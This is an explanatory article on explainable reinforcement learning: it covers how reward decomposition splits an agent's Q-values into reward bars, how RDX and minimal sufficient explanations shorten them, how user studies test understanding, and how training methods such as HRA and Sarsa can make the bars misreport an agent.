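# Reward breakdowns and learning curves as explanations of an agent's decisions

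## How a reward-trained agent chooses, and how understanding is tested

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a number (the reward) and then faces the next situation. Over many repetitions, the training procedure adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, drive simulated cars and land simulated rockets. Many of these agents choose actions using a neural network, whose numerical weights people cannot interpret as reasons. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such agents understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on the subject.

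A user of a reward-trained agent may see reward bars and learning curves, among other displays. Reward bars are a chart with a group of bars for each available action, and each bar in a group shows one kind of reward the agent forecasts from that action. A learning curve plots the agent's score against the amount of training. To read either display, a person needs to know what the agent computes when it chooses.

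### Choosing by forecast

Take a grid of six cells.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | A (start) | B | C: treasure, +10 |
| Bottom row | D | E: pit, −10 | F |

The agent starts in A and can move up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. Entering C brings a reward of 10, entering E brings a reward of −10, and entering either cell ends the game. Every other move brings a reward of 0. Each cell is a state, and the set of all states is the state space. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "right in A, right in B, up in D, up in F".

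Later reward counts for less than immediate reward. A discount factor, γ, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, the agent multiplies a reward one move later by 0.9 and a reward two moves later by 0.81.

The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the agent's forecast of the total discounted reward if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for action a and the later terms are the rewards that follow. In A, moving right brings 0 and the next move brings 10, so the Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving up or left in A runs into the wall and uses up a turn, which gives 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Moving down leads away from the treasure, and the agent then needs three more moves to reach it, which gives 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. The values for B are calculated in the same way.

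| State | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 |
| B | 9 | −10 | 8.1 | 10 |

The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. In both cells that is "right".

No agent begins with these numbers. In Q-learning, a standard training method, all the forecasts can start at 0, and after each move the agent shifts one of them part of the way towards a better estimate:

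Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is the best forecast available there, and α sets the size of the shift. With α = 0.5, the first step from B into the treasure raises the forecast for "right" in B from 0 to 5. The next time the agent goes from A to B, its forecast for "right" in A rises from 0 to half of 0.9 × 5, which is 2.25. Further games move the two forecasts towards 10 and 9. During training the agent makes some moves at random, since otherwise it might never try an action it currently rates low. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes the forecasts instead.

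So a Q-value is an estimate, and the agent acts on it even when it is wrong. Not all reward-trained agents choose by Q-value. Some training methods directly adjust a numerical preference for each action, and this preference does not represent an amount of reward.

### What the total leaves out

If the floor of B becomes slippery, so that one move in ten to the right ends in the pit, the Q-value of "right" in B becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. A treasure worth 8 on a dry floor would give the same Q-value, so a user who sees only the 8 cannot tell whether the move is safe or slightly dangerous.

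In a racing game described by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, a car swerves, and its Q-values do not reveal whether it did so to get closer to the goal or to avoid hitting an obstacle. As an invented example, suppose the Q-value is 5 for swerving and 1 for going straight. The road could be clear, with swerving bringing 5 points of progress and going straight bringing 1. The same Q-values would also result if both routes brought 5 points of progress but going straight carried a forecast crash penalty of −4. Comparing Q-values shows only which action the agent rates higher and by how much, as Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) note in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*.

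Real reward functions add together many more types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues count over ten for the strategy game Dota 2, including kills, deaths, assists and net worth. Reward bars show each type separately.

### What a user may want to know

People bring different questions to an explanation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists ten, from "What did it just do?" to "How do I avoid the failure modes?". Four of them matter most for reward bars and learning curves.

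A user may ask why the agent took one action or why it did not take another. The swerving car shows how these questions differ. In both versions of the example, the bars for swerving are 5 for progress and 0 for crashing. Only the bars for going straight reveal the obstacle, so a display limited to the chosen action would leave out the reason for the swerve.

A user may also ask what the agent generally prefers, such as speed over safety. One swerve is poor evidence of a general preference, so the user needs to see the agent in many situations. Finally, a user may ask whether the agent has learned well. A learning curve helps answer this because it shows whether the score rose and whether it has levelled off, but it does not explain why the car swerved at this corner.

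### One decision or the whole policy

Researchers call an explanation of a single decision local and an explanation of the agent's overall behaviour global. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain the policy, a particular sequence of moves or a particular action, and places reward decomposition (the training method behind reward bars) in the last group.

In the six-cell grid the distinction hardly matters, because the game continues in only four cells and anyone can print the best move for each. A video game has far too many states for that, so someone has to decide which ones to show the user. A policy summary is a short set of states or clips chosen to show how an agent generally behaves. One common rule selects states with a large gap between the best and worst Q-values. In the dry-floored grid the gap is 1.71 in A and 20 in B, so the rule would select B, the cell beside the pit,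 where a wrong move loses the most reward.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues point out in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* that local explanations and demonstrations can fill each other's gaps, because a local explanation doesn't cover what the agent does elsewhere and a set of demonstrations doesn't show what information the agent used. They add that studies of local explanations usually make a global choice without saying so, because the experimenters pick the states. Anderson and colleagues took the view that people can combine local explanations into an understanding of the whole agent, so they explained 14 decisions one at a time and then asked people about the agent as a whole. Whether this works must depend on which decisions are explained, since people won't learn how the agent behaves near a pit if none of the 14 involves one.

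### Five tests of understanding

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how the agent works. Researchers have to infer it from what people say and do, using several methods.

One way to test understanding is to ask people to describe how the agent works. After the last decision, Anderson and colleagues gave each participant the instruction "Please describe the steps in the agent's approach or method". They marked the answers against the basic ideas that the agent's designers wanted it to follow, such as maximising its score and attacking enemies rather than friends. This kind of test can reveal misconceptions that the experimenters didn't think to ask about. However, marking the answers is laborious and takes judgement, so two researchers first coded a fifth of them independently to check that they agreed.

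Prediction is easier to mark because the agent's actual move shows whether the answer was right. Before each decision in the same experiment, participants clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the answer may be easy to guess, that the test is awkward when there are very many actions, and that the explanation cannot mention the next action without giving the answer away. In the grid, anyone who assumes that the agent walks towards treasure will predict "right" in both A and B, even without knowing about the pit or the discount. Hoffman and colleagues advise experimenters to collect a confidence rating and a written justification with each prediction.

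In another test, people rank the agent's priorities. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained several agents in the same game with different rewards. One driving agent received 8 for being in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. For each pair of reward types, participants judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. The correct ranking does not always follow from the reward settings. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, an ordinary pill was worth 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20, yet the agent trained on those values concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them. The experimenters had to study the Q-values and actions over several full games before they could say what each agent preferred. Towers, Du and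 colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used a similar test in which people picked the agent's goal from a list of four, one of which was to lose a life as quickly as possible.

Experimenters can also show people two agents and ask which is better. Huber and colleagues asked participants which of two *Ms. Pac-Man* agents they would like to play on their behalf, and used the agents' average scores over 10,000 recorded steps as the ground truth. They regard this as a test of whether a person's trust matches what the agent can do. In *I Don't Think So* (2021), a study of how to summarise disagreements between policies, participants also chose the better performer from pairs of summary videos.

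The easiest way to test understanding is to ask people how well they understand. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and their questionnaire includes items such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works is satisfying". Because the ratings measure a feeling, the experimenter has no correct answer to compare them with.

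### Why the tests can disagree

These tests require different knowledge. Suppose a person knows the grid agent's priorities exactly, with treasure worth 10 and the pit worth −10. If the floor of B is slippery one time in ten, the agent moves right. If it is slippery six times in ten, the forecast for that move falls to 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and a well-trained agent does better to keep bumping into the wall forever, which earns 0. A person who ranks the agent's priorities perfectly can therefore still predict the wrong move. A person can also spot the stronger of two agents from a few clips without being able to explain what makes it stronger.

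Long before anyone tested reward bars, psychologists had found that different tests of understanding can give different results. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. They also cite a 1984 study in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it, so they recommend using more than one test. Anderson and colleagues did, and at some decisions the group with the best descriptions made the worst predictions.

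Self-ratings are the weakest substitute for the other measures. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well people said they understood an explanation and how often they identified the goal. In the work of Septon and colleagues, reward bars improved people's rankings but didn't make them more confident or satisfied than video summaries did. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which participants rated their understanding lower after taking a test of their mental models. This fits a broader finding, reported by Hoffman and colleagues, that people overestimate their grasp of complex systems until they have to explain them. Gyevnar and Towers still consider ratings useful for finding out which explanations people like, but they object to researchers declaring an explanation successful on ratings alone.

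A good mental model may not be enough either when people and machines work together. Shymanski et al. describe an argument by Buçinca and colleagues that neither subjective ratings nor tests of mental models predict well how much an explanation helps a human-machine team, and that experimenters should measure the team's performance directly.

None of the five tests checks whether the display is faithful, meaning that it reports what determines the agent's choice. Researchers can measure faithfulness without participants by comparing the display with the agent. If a set of reward bars is inaccurate, a person can read it perfectly and still be wrong about the agent.

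## How an agent's forecast is split into reward bars

On the slippery floor, the Q-value of 8 for moving right combines the expected reward from the treasure with the expected penalty from the pit. In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate forecast for each reward type and adds these forecasts to get the Q-value. Each reward bar shows one of the forecasts.

### Labelling the rewards

The designer of the task first sorts the rewards into types that mean something to a person. The grid has two, treasure and pit. If R_c(s, a) is the reward of type c for taking action a in state s, the whole reward is the sum over the types:

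R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

Entering cell C brings 10 of the treasure type and 0 of the pit type, and an ordinary move brings 0 of both.

This step often takes little work, because many designers already write the reward as a sum. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues used a game in which an agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random. They changed a few lines of the program so that each step returned a list of labelled rewards instead of a single number, such as 2 for the fruit at a certain location or −1 for a lightning strike. Some test environments now come with the labels built in. Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of a popular rocket-landing game, returns the reward in four parts: the landing or crash, "shaping" (explained below), main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel.

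There is no single correct set of types. A designer can split the same reward function in infinitely many ways (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017, *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*). The bars can show only the distinctions that the designer labelled. Erwig and colleagues gave every fruit location its own type, which made nine types with the lightning, so their chart could show which fruit the agent was heading for. A single "fruit" type would have made a simpler chart without that information.

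### Why the forecasts add up

The component Q-value, Q_c(s, a), is a Q-value that counts only rewards of type c. The components add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

This follows because each reward in the discounted total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … is a sum over types. Grouping the treasure terms separately from the pit terms doesn't change the total, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The split requires only that the rewards add up. Each type of reward can itself depend on the situation in a complicated way, as MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues note in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

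Here are the forecasts for cell B when one in ten moves to the right ends in the pit, with γ still 0.9.

| Action in B | Treasure | Pit | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 8.1 | −0.9 | 7.2 |
| Down | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Left | 7.29 | −0.81 | 6.48 |
| Right | 9 | −1 | 8 |

The bars for "right" are 9 and −1. They would be 8 and 0 on a dry floor with a treasure worth 8, so a user can now tell the two situations apart.

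All the components must be forecasts for the same policy. Suppose we calculated the treasure forecast for moving right in A as if the agent would then cross B, but the pit forecast as if it would stay in B and bump into the wall forever. The treasure forecast would be 8.1 and the pit forecast 0. Their sum, 8.1, is more than the 7.2 the agent can earn from A under the best policy.

### Training the separate forecasts

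Juozapaitis and colleagues train the components with decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ). After the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r_c for each reward type c and arrives in a new state s′. The update then has two steps.

1. Add up the components for each action available in s′, and find the action with the highest total. Call it a⁺.
2. Shift every component part of the way towards its own reward plus the discounted component value of a⁺:

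Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

Suppose the agent moves from A to B and its forecasts for B are already those in the table. "Right" has the highest total there, so it is a⁺. The move brings no reward, so the treasure forecast for "right" in A shifts towards 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the pit forecast towards 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. If both started at 0 and α is 0.5, they become 4.05 and −0.45.

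Their sum is 3.6, the same value ordinary Q-learning would have produced from this move (half of 0.9 × 8). The two match on every update when values are stored in a table, because the component values of a⁺ add up to the maximum that ordinary Q-learning uses. The agent therefore learns the same preferences between actions as it would without the labels. Some other algorithms update each component using the next action that is best for that component alone, and their bars can be misleading.

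The update rule came from research on teams of cooperating agents. Juozapaitis and colleagues replaced the team members with reward types and proved that the rule works.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Their theorem applies when the agent stores its forecasts in a table and training meets the usual conditions for Q-learning. The agent must update every action in every state infinitely often. The step size α must shrink slowly enough that the step sizes add up to infinity, but fast enough that their squares add up to a finite number. Then, with probability 1, every component forecast converges to the true expected reward of its type under the optimal policy.

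The total was already known to converge. The new result is that each component converges too. Accurate bars require this, because two wrong components can add up to a correct total. The guarantee also covers actions the agent rejects, such as going straight in the swerving example.

The proof took extra work because the usual argument for Q-learning requires each update to bring the forecasts closer, on average, to fixed correct values. This may not happen early in drQ training, because the best next action keeps changing, so a component may be forecasting the rewards of one policy now and of another soon after. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the usual argument applies after a finite number of updates. Roughly, the total settles first, and once the best actions stop changing, each component forecasts the rewards of a fixed policy.

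The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, so it guarantees nothing about the bars of a half-trained agent. It also doesn't cover neural networks.

Juozapaitis and colleagues built a neural-network version, drDQN. It follows DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with neural networks, which stores past moves, trains on random batches of them and uses an older copy of the network to calculate its targets. drDQN forecasts each reward type separately for each action. The action with the highest total forecast in the older copy is a⁺, and the forecast for each reward type is trained towards that type's reward plus its forecast for a⁺.

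MacGlashan and colleagues extended decomposition to actor-critic agents, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network forecasts Q-values. They gave the critic one output per reward type, trained each output on its own reward, and summed the outputs when updating the actor. Learning many forecasts is harder than learning one, and this basic version scored clearly worse than the undecomposed agent across eight simulated control tasks.

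Part of the trouble came from a safeguard against overestimating reward. The original agent keeps two critics and uses the lower of their forecasts. Choosing the lower forecast separately for each reward type made the totals too low, so MacGlashan and colleagues took all the components from whichever critic had the lower total. With this correction and a method for balancing conflicting updates, the decomposed agent slightly outscored the original overall. A designer can therefore add reward bars to such an agent without making it noticeably worse at its task.

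### Comparing two actions

A full chart soon becomes crowded. An agent with four actions and eight reward types has 32 bars, and the tallest may not affect the choice. In the table for B, the treasure bars for "up" and "right" are both large, but only the 0.9 difference between them favours moving right. MacGlashan and colleagues give the example of a reward type that is large but almost equal for every action, so removing it would hardly change what the agent does.

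Erwig and colleagues therefore proposed the reward difference explanation, or RDX, for the question "why this action and not that one?". For each reward type, it subtracts the forecast for the rejected action from the forecast for the preferred one:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason against it. Comparing "right" with "up" in B gives differences of +0.9 for treasure and −0.1 for the pit. The agent accepts a slightly higher forecast loss from the pit because going right reaches the treasure sooner. With eight reward types, an RDX has eight bars instead of 32.

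In the interface built by Juozapaitis and colleagues, a user loads a trained agent and a recorded game, steps through the game, and selects any two actions to compare, including actions the agent was never close to choosing.

### Cutting the reasons down

Even eight bars may be more than a person needs. The minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, keeps only enough of them to show why the preferred action wins. As an invented example, suppose that an agent driving a car prefers overtaking a lorry to staying behind it, with these differences:

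| Reward type | Overtaking minus staying behind |
|---|---|
| Progress | +9 |
| Smooth driving | +3 |
| Clear view | +2 |
| Collisions | −5 |
| Fuel | −2 |

The first half of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The disadvantages here add up to 5 + 2 = 7, so the program adds advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds 7. Progress alone contributes 9, so MSX⁺ contains only progress.

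The second half, MSX⁻, shows why all the advantages in MSX⁺ are necessary. The program removes the smallest advantage from MSX⁺, adds up the rest, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs that sum. In the example, removing progress leaves 0. Either disadvantage alone exceeds 0, and the rule prefers the larger one, so MSX⁻ contains only collisions. The user sees two bars, +9 for progress and −5 for collisions.

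If progress were worth only +6, it would no longer outweigh the 7 points of disadvantages, so the program would add smooth driving, for a total of 9. Without smooth driving, the sum falls to 6, and the disadvantages exceed that only when collisions and fuel are both counted. The explanation would then show four of the five bars. When the two actions are closer in value, the explanation can usually leave out fewer bars.

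In symbols, with d as the sum of the disadvantages and v as the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member:

- MSX⁺ is the smallest set M of reward types for which the sum of Δ_c over M is greater than d.
- MSX⁻ is the smallest set M of reward types for which the sum of −Δ_c over M is greater than v.

If several sets are equally small, the program picks the one with the largest sum. If the preferred action has no disadvantages, there is nothing to outweigh, so both halves are empty.

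The shortened chart is enough to show which action the agent prefers, but it can give the wrong margin. In the first example, overtaking is ahead by 9 − 5 = 4 on the visible bars, while the full difference is 7. A user who wants to know how close the decision was still needs the Q-values.

How much shorter the explanation gets depends on the task. In the fruit game, Erwig and colleagues found that three fruits were enough to justify moving right over moving up, because their combined advantage of 0.22 exceeded the total advantage of 0.20 for moving up. One fruit was enough to justify moving right over moving left. Across all pairs of actions, one reward type sufficed in the vast majority of cases. That game has a separate reward type for each fruit, so a single nearby fruit can easily decide a move. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks where broad concerns, such as speed and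 safety, conflict at every step.

### Shaping rewards in Lunar Lander

The best-known use of these charts by experts is Juozapaitis and colleagues' case study of their own agents in *Lunar Lander*. The agent controls a small rocket above a landing pad. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, it has four actions: firing the main, left or right engine, and doing nothing. It observes eight numbers, including the rocket's position, speed and tilt. The game ends with a reward of +100 if the rocket comes to rest and −100 if it crashes or leaves the screen.

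An untrained agent almost never lands, so it would rarely meet the +100. Designers deal with this by adding shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for progress towards the goal. The game's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, calculates a running score for the rocket's situation:

−100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 for each leg on the ground

After each move, the agent receives the change in this score. It also loses 0.3 points for each frame the main engine fires and 0.03 for each frame a side engine fires. The rocket starts about 1.4 above the pad in the code's units, so a complete descent earns about 140 points for distance alone, more than the bonus for landing.

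Juozapaitis and colleagues split this reward into eight types: crashing, landing safely, the two fuel penalties, and separate shaping rewards for tilt, leg contact, distance and speed. Their drDQN agent learned to land consistently. They then examined why it fired the main engine when the rocket was close to the pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most. The MSX consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and the rewards for landing and crashing had hardly any influence. They found the same pattern in most of the other decisions they examined.

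This surprised them. A designer who adds shaping rewards as a temporary aid wants the agent's decisions to depend on landing. If the shaping rewards determine those decisions instead, the agent may behave badly in situations where slowing down and getting closer don't lead to a safe landing.

However, the bars don't quite prove that the crash penalty is unimportant. They compare two actions taken for a single frame, a fiftieth of a second, before the agent returns to its usual policy. A capable agent can correct one bad frame, so its forecast of crashing may be nearly the same for both actions even if the penalty mattered a great deal while it was learning to fly.

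MacGlashan and colleagues found signs of this in a version of the game with adjustable engine power. They measured each reward type's influence by how much the agent's preferred adjustment to its action would change without it. Averaged over ten training runs, the crash penalty's influence started high and then fell, while the shaping rewards for position, tilt and speed kept a large influence to the end. They too suspected that the agents over-relied on shaping.

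Changing the reward and retraining the agent is one way to check such a diagnosis. MacGlashan and colleagues did this with a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the agent's forecasts of forward progress were close to zero. The robot seemed to be standing still to avoid a fall. When they started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1 during training, the robot made significantly more progress early on. Juozapaitis and colleagues report no such test for the lander. Retraining is necessary because the components describe only the current policy, and an agent trained with different weights may behave in ways the old bars don't predict.

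### From faster learning to explanation

The idea of separate forecasts is older than its use for explanation. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) wanted to build a complex agent out of simpler ones. Each subagent learned Q-values for its own reward function, and a central arbitrator chose the action with the highest total Q-value. They found that the whole agent would behave optimally if the subagents learned with Sarsa, which forecasts the rewards of the policy the agent is following. The result was worse if each subagent used Q-learning on its own reward.

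The idea of a minimal sufficient explanation came from automated planning, where the program is given the probability of each outcome and doesn't have to learn by trial and error. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) explained the recommendations of two such programs, one that advised students on courses and one that prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands. Each statement in an explanation reported how often the recommended action would lead to a rewarded situation, for example that taking a pair of courses would complete a degree requirement "about 0.86 times". An explanation used the fewest statements needed to prove that the recommended action was best, even if everything left out earned the worst possible reward. For the course adviser, one statement was enough in 134 of 182 situations, and two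 were enough in the rest.

Khan and colleagues also asked 37 computer science students to each judge three of these explanations. In 59% of the 111 judgements, the student understood the explanation without further information. The students repeatedly asked why one action was better than another, especially when they had preferred the other. Khan and colleagues extended their program to make that comparison.

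An RDX starts from the students' question and compares only two actions, so it doesn't have to prove that the chosen one beats every alternative. The MSX built on it uses the agent's forecasts of the disadvantages instead of a worst case. Both changes tend to make the explanation shorter. Khan and colleagues gave a second version of the older method, with one term for each value of each reward variable, and it explained decisions in the course-advising problem, which has 117.4 million states, in about a second. Erwig and colleagues therefore understate the older method when they argue that it used a separate component for every state and so suited only small problems.

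Van Seijen and colleagues returned to the idea of separate forecasts in 2017 to speed up learning. A forecast about one pellet in *Ms. Pac-Man* depends on much less of the screen than a forecast of the whole score, so it is easier to learn. They gave each pellet, fruit and ghost its own component, and their agent scored 25,304 from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) credits Erwig and colleagues (2018) with applying the technique to explanation. They trained their components with a method like Sarsa, which includes the agent's random exploratory moves in its forecasts. Users normally watch the agent after training, when it no longer makes those moves. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2018 paper, switched to drQ so that the bars would describe the policy users see.

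## When reward bars misreport the agent

Suppose the chart for the swerving car shows a crash penalty of −4 for "go straight". A user could take this to mean that the agent forecasts a loss of 4 points from crashing, that a car going straight would actually lose about 4 points this way on average, or that the risk of crashing is why the car swerved. Any of these can be true without the others. The chart may correctly report the agent's forecast when the forecast itself is badly wrong, and even an accurate forecast may not have affected the choice.

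Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, draw a similar distinction between explaining an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of those outcomes, but they study the agent's inputs rather than its reward types. In their example, a car follows road signs that give the direction and distance to its destination, and at the first junction both turns lead there by equally long routes. The direction on the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect how far it travels. The car ignores the distance, which only helps an observer predict the length of the trip. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), showed that dividing the credit for a Q-value among the inputs explains the prediction, not the agent's behaviour or performance.

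An agent that chooses actions by forecasting each component of the reward and adding the forecasts can display those same forecasts as bars, so the bars normally match its forecasts. Whether the forecasts match the rewards the agent will receive depends on the training method.

### Forecasts for incompatible futures

The method that van Seijen and colleagues used for *Ms. Pac-Man* is called the hybrid reward architecture (HRA). It trains each component by ordinary Q-learning on one reward type, so the update for type c moves the forecast towards

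r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

where the maximum is the best forecast for that type alone. In drQ, by contrast, every component uses the action with the highest total. An HRA component therefore forecasts how much of its own reward the agent could collect if it pursued nothing else from the next move onwards.

Suppose an agent has three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Going left ends the game with 10 points of type A. Going right ends it with 8 points of type B. Waiting earns 0 points and leaves the agent where it is.

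| Action | HRA: A | HRA: B | HRA: total | drQ: A | drQ: B | drQ: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The two methods differ only in the value they assign to waiting. After waiting, the agent could go left for 10, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 now, or right for 8, which is worth 7.2. It cannot do both, but HRA adds the two forecasts and gets 16.2. The agent waits, faces the same choice again, and keeps waiting forever, earning nothing. drQ calculates both components for the same next action, left, so waiting is worth 9 + 0 = 9 and the agent goes left at once.

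The HRA bars show 9 points of A and 7.2 of B for an action that earns neither. They still explain why the agent waits, because it chose by comparing these totals. A developer who knows how HRA works can use them to find the fault, but they will mislead a user who reads them as predictions.

In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) worked out when HRA favors waiting over collecting a reward. If the agent can collect only one of two rewards, r₁ and r₂, HRA assigns waiting a value of γr₁ + γr₂. This exceeds the larger reward whenever γ is greater than the larger reward divided by r₁ + r₂. With rewards of 10 and 8, the threshold is 10/18, or about 0.56. They call a state like this an attractor. Adding some random moves doesn't solve the problem, because the agent rates waiting above either reward and isn't just stuck between equally good options. It can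 also wander around a group of such states without collecting anything.

Attractors are common when an agent has to move around. In another example from Laroche and colleagues, the agent stands against a wall, with a fruit worth 1 point two moves away in each of the other three directions. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. With γ = 0.9, HRA gives walking into the wall a total of 2.43 and moving towards any of the fruits 2.36, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

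Laroche and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts. With γ at 0.9, an agent trained in this way went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, distant fruits hardly counted and the agent played almost optimally. But because distant fruits counted so little, the agent could no longer pick them out when the researchers added random noise to the rewards. An agent whose components all used the combined agent's next action, as in drQ, played well with γ at 0.9 and coped better with the noise.

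Van Seijen and colleagues knew that HRA's total was generally not the optimal Q-value, but an agent can play well as long as the totals rank its actions sensibly. They also tried a version in which every component forecasts its reward as if the agent moved at random. Because these forecasts all assume the same policy, they add up to that policy's Q-value, but the agent doesn't follow that policy. In the example above, the bars for waiting would be about 4.3 for A and 3.4 for B. The agent would correctly go left, but the chart would still show some B that it would never collect. This version scored better than standard HRA in a fruit-collecting task. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an agent's bars are accurate, which matters because some later user studies displayed HRA forecasts.

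### Stuck below the treasure

Juozapaitis and colleagues measured how far HRA's components can be from the correct values. Their test environment, Cliffworld, is a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. The agent loses 10 points for falling off a cliff and gains 10 for gold, 1 for the smaller treasure and 15 for the larger one. The game ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best route goes around a line of cliffs to the larger treasure.

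Three agents were trained on the grid, one with HRA, one with drDQN and one with a neural-network version of decomposed Sarsa. The grid is small enough to calculate exactly how much of each reward type an agent's current policy would earn. These exact values were compared with the learned components repeatedly during training, and the absolute differences were averaged. For drDQN and Sarsa, the average difference fell almost to zero, and both agents learned the best route. HRA's components remained far from the exact values, and its agent never learned the route.

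The HRA agent's behaviour was strangest in the cell directly below the treasure. One move up would have collected it, but the agent moved right, hit the wall and stayed there until the game ran out. HRA and drDQN made similar forecasts for the treasure, but HRA also forecast gold for each of the three moves that did not end the game. Its gold component treated the gold as still available after the agent hit the wall, but not after it took the treasure. In fact, the agent never went back for the gold. The discount factor was 0.99, so delaying the treasure by one move lowered its forecast by only 1%, and a small forecast of gold was enough to change the decision.

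HRA also failed in *Lunar Lander*. Its policy kept getting worse during training, and the rocket either flew off the screen or toppled over. In one state shortly before a crash, the RDX showed a higher predicted reward for doing nothing than for firing the main engine, because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilt. Juozapaitis and colleagues concluded that the agent was ending the game early to escape further penalties. The crash penalty may have had little effect on this choice, because HRA predicts that penalty by assuming the agent will do everything it can to avoid crashing from the next move on.

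### Accidents the finished agent no longer causes

All of decomposed Sarsa's components describe the same policy, so it avoids HRA's fault. However, that policy includes the random moves the agent makes during training. Suppose the agent in the six-cell grid, with a dry floor, makes one move in ten at random, so that one move in forty from B takes it down into the pit. Sarsa then learns a pit forecast of about −0.24 for moving right in A. When training ends and the random moves stop, the agent walks straight to the treasure, so the correct forecast is 0.

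This effect was large in the strategy game used by Anderson and colleagues. Their agent trained for 30,000 games, while the share of random moves, some of which were attacks on friendly units, fell from 90% to 10%. The trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit if it had an alternative, yet its bars often showed heavy expected losses from damage to friendly units, even for attacks on enemies. The researchers called this "paranoia" and considered it a kind of bug in the agent's forecasts, though few of their participants noticed it.

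Cutting the random moves to almost none would not fix the bars, because a chart also covers the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn accurate forecasts for them. With drQ, the agent can explore as much as it needs without distorting the bars.

How much this matters depends on the task. In Cliffworld, the Sarsa components came close to the exact values, although that agent also made 10% of its moves at random. If an agent keeps exploring after training, Sarsa's forecasts are the right ones to show.

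### Penalties with positive forecasts

Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that the HRA lander had very large positive forecasts for some penalties, which is impossible because a penalty can't be above 0. They traced the problem to Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a neural network's weights. Adam adapts the size of its adjustments during training, and early on this could push the forecast for a penalty slightly above 0. Training then used that forecast to calculate targets for other forecasts, which amplified the error.

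One of their examples was the penalty for speed, but a positive forecast there is not necessarily a mistake, because slowing down earns points in the standard game. MacGlashan and colleagues found a clearer case in the crash penalty, which can never be positive. After their agent had learned to land, its crash forecasts wavered around 0. This is about right for an agent that rarely crashes, but a user could read a bar slightly above 0 as a reward for crashing. The problem was worst when the agent trained on only its latest 20,000 moves instead of the usual million.

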